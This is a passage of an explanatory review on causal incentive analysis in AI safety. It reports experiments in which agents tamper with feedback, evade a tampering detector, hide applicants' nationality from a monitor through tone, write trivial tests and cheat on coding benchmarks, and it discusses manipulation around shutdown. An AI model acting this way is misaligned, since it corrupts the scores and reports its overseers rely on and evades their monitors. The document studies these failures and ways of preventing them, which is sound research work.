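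The condition on inputs is there because a coarse description can make a fixed rule appear to adapt. Suppose a thermostat turns on the cooling above 25 degrees, and the simpler model records any temperature above 20 as "warm". The cooling rarely runs on warm days in spring, when most of them are below 25 degrees, but it runs on most warm days in summer. In the simpler model, the thermostat seems to have changed its response to warmth, even though its rule is the same.

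Under this result, components that never adapt to one another or to the world can't become an agent just by being connected. The result doesn't cover a planner that searches through a predictor's forecasts, because such a planner adapts when the forecasts change, even if its own program stays the same. Jørgensen and colleagues describe the proposition as a first example and leave a fuller theory of when collective agents emerge to future work.

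They also tested how far the idea applies when a one-agent description is only approximate. In a simulation, five countries with 1,000 citizens in total decide how much to pollute. The researchers changed the citizens' preferences and used a model with one agent per country to predict the resulting pollution. For comparison, they also predicted it by ignoring the change in preferences:

| How each country decides | Average error, one agent per country | Average error, ignoring the change |
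|---|---|---|
| Citizens report their preferences honestly because of a system of payments, and the country maximises their total utility | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| The median vote wins | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| A randomly chosen citizen decides | 5.077 | 4.645 |

The countries behaved much like single agents under the first two procedures but not under the third. Under the first, the match is exact in theory because the citizens' total utility has the same mathematical form as the utility that the model gives each country. The result for the random citizen is harder to interpret because any model would have difficulty predicting a random choice. Still, the table suggests that whether a group acts as one agent depends on how it combines its members' choices, not only on who the members are.

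The theory describes components that have finished adapting to one another. Learning systems can instead keep changing in cycles, which the equations don't capture.

### Pairing a disinterested predictor with a planner

The actor-critic proof uses only the critic's estimates, so it holds for any source of correct forecasts, whatever that source's incentives. If an honest predictor with no stake in the outcome forecasts the reward from every action, and a planner takes the action with the highest forecast, the pair maximises reward. If the planner would gain by tampering with its evaluator, it can use the predictor to find out how.

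The critic's lack of an incentive to influence the actor still matters, because it affects which goal the two pursue together. Suppose that going left always earns 1, while going right earns 0 or 6 with equal probability, for an average of 3. A critic that correctly estimates 3 for going right has an average squared error of 9 there. A critic that estimates 0 for going right sends the actor left, where the critic's error is zero.

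Within a round, the critic can't gain by giving dishonest estimates, because its estimates don't change the action. But the rule it uses to make them affects what the actor learns, and therefore the critic's own later scores. If developers kept whichever critic had the lowest error after the actor had adapted, they would select the dishonest one, and the pair would pursue predictability instead of reward. Kenton and colleagues leave open which agents learn to exploit such causal paths. The training rules for the Scientist AI forbid this kind of selection, so a planner that uses the Scientist AI should at least pursue the planner's own objective.

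That is a benefit if people can read the objective in the system's code, as they could with the scaffold Bengio and colleagues propose. A learned planner, like the actor, would have no such code for auditors to read.

A predictor trained on a fixed dataset can still let the pair adapt to a changed world, unlike the frozen critic, because the Scientist AI answers questions in a context that the user supplies. If the planner includes in that context the fact that someone has swapped the states, a good predictor will change its forecasts without any retraining, and the planner will go left.

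Bengio and colleagues limit their guarantees to the predictor. They write in the abstract that the guarantees "do not preclude the use of the Predictor as part of an agentic system". They place the safety of agents built on the predictor outside the paper's scope, along with deliberate misuse and questions designed to fool the predictor.

A planner could produce such questions without anyone intending it. Bengio and colleagues' argument that serious harm would require many coordinated errors is weaker when something searches for the errors. Suppose a guardrail mistakenly approves one harmful plan in a thousand. A user who proposes one harmful plan will probably fail, but if a planner considers 10,000 harmful plans because their expected reward is high, about ten should pass, and it may well choose one of them. The predictor's errors needn't be coordinated, since the planner selects the ones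 that help it.

Training the planner behind the guardrail could make this worse. Kenton and colleagues analyse an agent whose actions a human can override, and find that the agent's decision rule generally adapts to the rule for overriding. A planner trained while a guardrail blocks some of its plans has a similar reason to learn which plans get through. Analysing the predictor alone can't reveal this, because only a planner can exploit the guardrail's errors.

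Bengio and colleagues also leave open whether their predictors remain safe when several of them interact. Systems with other designs may not. For example, neither of the two counterfactual oracles described earlier had an incentive to harm the bank, but together they more than doubled its failure rate.

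## Do trained systems act on the incentives that the diagrams show?

The incentive tests describe optimal policies, but a trained system may never discover a kind of influence that would serve its objective. It may also keep a behavior that its objective gives it no incentive for, like the Q-learning agents that kept cooperating in Krueger and colleagues' experiments.

If a diagram has no path from a planner's action through its reward function to its reward, and its arrows and utility node are right, then the planner has no incentive to alter the function. The diagram alone doesn't show that the planner is unlikely to alter it, because that also depends on what the planner learned in training and what it does by accident. Nor does it show that the system is safe, since safety also depends on everything else the system might do.

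Experimenters can test how far incentives predict behaviour by training similar agents with and without the offending path.

### Asking about one action and taking another

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, ran an early test of this kind in REALab, a simulated 3D world for studying tampering. An agent collects apples in a room. Small apples are worth 1, and a large apple worth 10 lies behind a door that opens when the agent stands on a sensor. Taking the large apple ends the episode, so the agent should collect the small ones first.

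The simulation stores each feedback score as the distance between two blocks, and the agent learns from whatever distance it reads. The agent can push the blocks, so the causal diagram has a path from its action through the blocks to its score.

Decoupled approval trains the agent on a supervisor's scores of how good actions are in the long run, so the agent needs to maximise only the next score. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one and asks the supervisor to score the other, and training adjusts the policy only for the scored action.

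```
action taken -------> blocks ------+
                                   |
                                   v
action asked about -> approval -> score
```

Suppose the supervisor gives 1 for working and 0 for pushing the blocks, and pushing the blocks adds 10 to whatever score comes next. An agent that always asks about the action it takes gets 10 for pushing and 1 for working, so it learns to push. Under decoupled approval, if the agent pushes the blocks with probability p, the average scores are:

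asking about working: 1 + 10p

asking about pushing: 0 + 10p

Working scores one point more whatever p is, so training moves the agent towards working. The tampering still corrupts both scores, but it does so equally.

The proof assumes that tampering adds the same amount to every answer. An action that raised only its own approval would break this assumption, which Uesato and colleagues consider too strong for many real settings. The protection also depends on this way of updating the policy. The policy as a whole still affects the blocks, so developers who kept the policy with the highest recorded scores could reward tampering again.

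| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| True rewards that the agent cannot alter | 6% | 14.8 |

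The agent in the last row gains nothing by moving the blocks, so its 6% is probably the rate of accidents. The better of the two decoupled agents had the same rate. Maximising only the next score already helped a great deal. Agents with ordinary approval tampered when they came across the blocks on their way to the apples, but did not go looking for them.

The detector was a neural network that penalised the agent and ended the episode when it was more than 50% confident that the agent was tampering. It caught every case of tampering by an agent that had not trained against it. An agent that did train against it learned to move the two blocks alternately, a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes, so the detector had made the path harder to use but had not removed it.

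These figures come from only two or three training runs per method, and the supervisor was a program that had already learned the task from the true rewards. The experiment is good evidence that removing the path changes behaviour, but people may not be able to give approval of that quality.

### Rewarding one step at a time

*MONA* uses language models to test a related method, introduced earlier and also called MONA. The method replaces later rewards with an overseer's approval, which is based on how useful each step looks for the rest of the task.

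In the first experiment, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash writes ten tests for a programming problem and then writes code to pass them. The evaluator scores the tests on whether they are correct and valid, but not on how well they cover the problem. It scores the code mainly by how many of the model's own tests it passes. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very simple tests that poor code could pass, so it got high measured reward but did poorly on held-out tests. With MONA, it got lower measured reward but wrote code that did better on the held-out tests. The researchers ran each method ten times. They told the model it was a "bad programmer" to leave room for improvement, which makes the setting somewhat artificial.

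In the second test, the model rewrites a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decides from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalises any mention of nationality. In the invented data, the right decision matches the applicant's cash flow 70% of the time and nationality every time. The model trained in the ordinary way learned to convey nationality through tone, which the monitor did not detect. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and an otherwise identical English teacher's finances critically. When the researchers changed the nationalities and kept everything else the same, this model's score fell sharply. The MONA model's score did not fall sharply, and it was about as high as possible without using nationality.

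The third test is a small grid in which an agent earns a point for pushing a box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but an agent that blocks the camera can push in two boxes. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports from the published data that ordinary training led to cheating in 91.5% of cases and the intended behaviour in 7.7%. With MONA, the figures were 0.0% and 99.9%.

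MONA's drawback is that it cannot reward a good strategy whose merit the overseer fails to see. *MONA* gives the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that top players at first took for a blunder. In theory, MONA loses nothing if the overseer knows the true long-term value of every action. If the overseer instead values actions by what a particular expert would achieve afterwards, MONA does at least as well as that expert.

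Real overseers would be less reliable than the one in the grid. Heath replaced it with classifiers trained on examples. In the best run, the agent never cheated, but it did what was intended only 11.9% of the time. That run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original. The absence of cheating is weak evidence, because an agent that usually fails at the task may also be unable to cheat.

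The overseer must also avoid judging by results. In a variant of the loan test, a frozen model finished each task, and the resulting score was used as the approval for the first step. The model in training learned to signal nationality to the frozen model. A diagram would have shown this problem in advance, because a path runs from the rewritten application through the frozen model's decision to the approval.

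### Missed incentives and old habits

An experiment in an appendix to *MONA* had a less clear result. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and each had the higher spending limit in exactly half of them. They would have earned most by letting the agent with the higher limit win each auction for a penny. Ordinary training rewarded this, and the agents tried it by telling each other their limits or encoding them in their opening bids. Their rewards jumped, but they always drifted back to bidding up to their limits, which is how the MONA agents bid too. The researchers suspect that long episodes and two agents learning at once made the arrangement hard to learn.

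In one run of the loan test, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's score, so that it rewarded the model for mentioning nationality. The model still did not mention it and kept hiding it in the tone. The researchers think the model was already disinclined to mention nationality before this training began.

Carey's example of a two-digit lock helps explain why learners miss incentives that take several decisions to exploit. The lock opens only with the code 99. An agent that sets the first digit to 9 has a control incentive on the second, but if it sets the first to 8, it has no such incentive because no second digit will open the lock. A half-trained agent can therefore lack an incentive that every optimal agent has, and acquire it with further training.

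To guard against this, an analyst can treat all the decisions except one as ordinary variables and look for a path. Carey proves that if no path exists, that decision has no control incentive on the variable, whatever policy the agent follows for its other decisions. The proof covers only one agent, so the method would not detect the joint steering by the actor and critic described in the previous section.

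### Coding agents and their tests

A coding agent's evaluator is often among the files that the agent is editing. *Truthgate* (2026) points out that benchmarks such as SWE-bench run their tests on the files as the agent leaves them. It also describes ImpossibleBench, a set of programming tasks that frontier models often passed even though no honest solution can pass them.

*Coding or Cheating?* (2026) began as a search for hard training tasks, during which the researchers noticed that models were getting answers without working them out. Nearly every frontier model they tested tried to cheat, even in a hardened environment, and the attempts recurred across problems. Some models kept cheating after inferring that they were in a sandboxed test. Because the researchers were looking for difficult tasks, cheating may well be less common in everyday work.

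The table sorts three kinds of cheating on ImpossibleBench, and two from the *MONA* experiments, by whether a diagram would have given warning:

| What the model does | Path to the score | Would a diagram show it? |
|---|---|---|
| Edits the tests | Action → tests → score | Yes, if the tests have their own node |
| Redefines "equals" so that comparisons succeed | Action → comparison → score | Only if the modeller knows that submitted code can change the comparison |
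| Writes code that recognises the test cases | Action → code → score | No, because honest code uses the same path |
| Sets itself easy tests | Tests → code's results → later score | Yes |
| Hides nationality in its tone | Rewritten text → decision → later score | Yes |

A model that writes code to recognise the test cases exploits a weak evaluator without altering it. MONA doesn't prevent this, because the model can do it in a single step.

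None of the benchmark results shows which incentive produced the cheating. A model's parameters normally stay fixed during such a test, so passing does not reinforce the cheating, which must come from the model's earlier training or from the instructions. A better experiment would control the training too. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) does this by training four small open models on a leaky evaluator and then auditing them with a strict evaluator that never affects training. The gap between the two pass rates measures how much of the score comes from cheating.

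*Truthgate* cites evidence that models rewarded for cheating in real production coding environments can also misbehave more broadly. A diagram of one coding task has no path for this effect, because it depends on how the model generalises.

### How hard do models pursue a goal?

An incentive predicts behaviour better when a system uses all its abilities to raise its score. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured how far language models do this with a goal stated in the prompt. They define goal-directedness as

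(actual score − random score) / (best score that its abilities allow − random score)

For example, suppose an agent has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Random choices would give an average height of 15 cm, and the agent measures well enough to reach 18 cm. If it builds a 17 cm tower, its goal-directedness is 2/3, because it gains 2 of the 3 cm it could have gained over random choices. An agent with poor skills can still score 1 by making full use of them.

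The researchers first tested each skill separately. In one test, a model had to estimate a block's height from noisy measurements, which it could repeat. They then simulated how well a model with those skills would do on a larger task and compared the result with how well the model actually did.

Most of the eight models fell short of full goal-directedness, especially when a task required measuring. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. All eight took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only the first part of a larger job. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but it measured each one only once before building its towers. In a separate test, Gemini 2.0 Flash did better when told to "really go for it", but still not as well as its skills allowed.

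Models like these might also fail to use a kind of tampering that would benefit them. But these models date from early 2025 or before, and Everitt and colleagues left out reasoning models, which kept making up the environment's replies. The results are therefore a poor guide to how agents behave in late 2026.

The measure also covers only the goal in the prompt. A model may skip measurements because it has learned to give short answers, so it can score low while strongly pursuing something else. It is also difficult to separate lack of effort from lack of ability. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) therefore also checks the network's internal activity for information about the goal.

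### Is it the right diagram?

An analyst can get the utility node wrong even with access to the training code. Uesato and colleagues' Q-learning method includes a correction for how often the agent asks about each action. When they removed it, tampering in REALab rose from 12% to 19%, although the feedback was the same. In a simpler case, the uncorrected method converged on tampering. An analyst who looked only at the feedback would draw the same diagram for both versions.

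The incentives that a diagram shows also depend on the choice of variables, as they did for the actor and critic. Carey shows that the same problem arises for a single Q-learning agent. If the modeller takes the agent's utility to be its own estimate of the reward, its control incentive on the future state disappears from the diagram.

Software can do part of the checking. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* describes PyCID, an open-source Python library. Once the user has entered the variables and arrows and marked the decisions and utilities, the library computes the incentives for a single agent. For several agents, *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (2021) shows how PyCID draws the diagram, splits the problem into smaller games, and finds policies that no agent would benefit from changing at any stage.

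PyCID is useful for large diagrams, where people overlook paths, and for rechecking a design after each change. But it analyses only what the user enters, so it can't find an arrow that the user missed.

### Carey's assessment

In the Oxford thesis that also introduced impact incentives, Carey considers the framework most useful for organising safety problems and remedies that had seemed separate. The framework has been only partly successful in practice. By 2024 few researchers had used its concepts in experiments, and the main example was Farquhar and colleagues' study using a simulated news service.

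The graphical tests suit a fairly narrow range of cases, in which the analyst knows which variables affect which but not by how much. She can't draw the graph if she knows less than this, and if she has plenty of experimental data, she may be able to measure the behaviour she cares about directly.

The graph doesn't show how strong an incentive is, and this strength is hard to measure even in principle. Measuring it requires comparing what happened with what would have happened on the same occasion if a variable had responded to a different decision. No experiment can observe both, so the analyst needs further assumptions or a different definition.

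Richens and Everitt's theorem suggests a way round the shortage of causal knowledge. If a capable agent must have a causal model of its environment, perhaps designers could extract that model from the agent. Carey is doubtful, because real systems cope with only some changes to their environment and may not have a full model. Any causal knowledge they do have is spread over many parameters. The theorem also doesn't guarantee the kind of counterfactual knowledge needed to measure an incentive.

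The thesis's chapter on shutdown, written with Everitt, shows how a system can lack a dangerous incentive and still be unsafe. In its example, a user is equally likely to gain 1 or lose 1 from talking to a chatbot, and shutting it down gives 0. If the chatbot leaves her decision alone and obeys it, she gains (1 + 0)/2 = 1/2 on average. If it manipulates her into asking for the opposite of what is good for her and then obeys, she loses 1/2 on average.

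Utility indifference is a method that compensates an agent for whatever it would lose by being shut down, so the agent gains nothing by influencing the shutdown request. But the agent may have no reason to keep the shutdown button working, tell the user what she needs to know, or avoid creating other agents that ignore the button.

Carey and Everitt prove that the user can expect not to lose overall if three conditions hold:

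- The agent shuts down when she asks.
- She asks whenever, given what she knows, she should expect to do better by shutting it down.
- Shutting it down would not itself leave her with an expected loss.

Whether she asks at the right time depends on what she knows, and no one has worked out how to give an agent an incentive to tell her enough. Carey recommends that future work start from problems like this one and use incentive concepts where they help, instead of developing the concepts first and then looking for applications.
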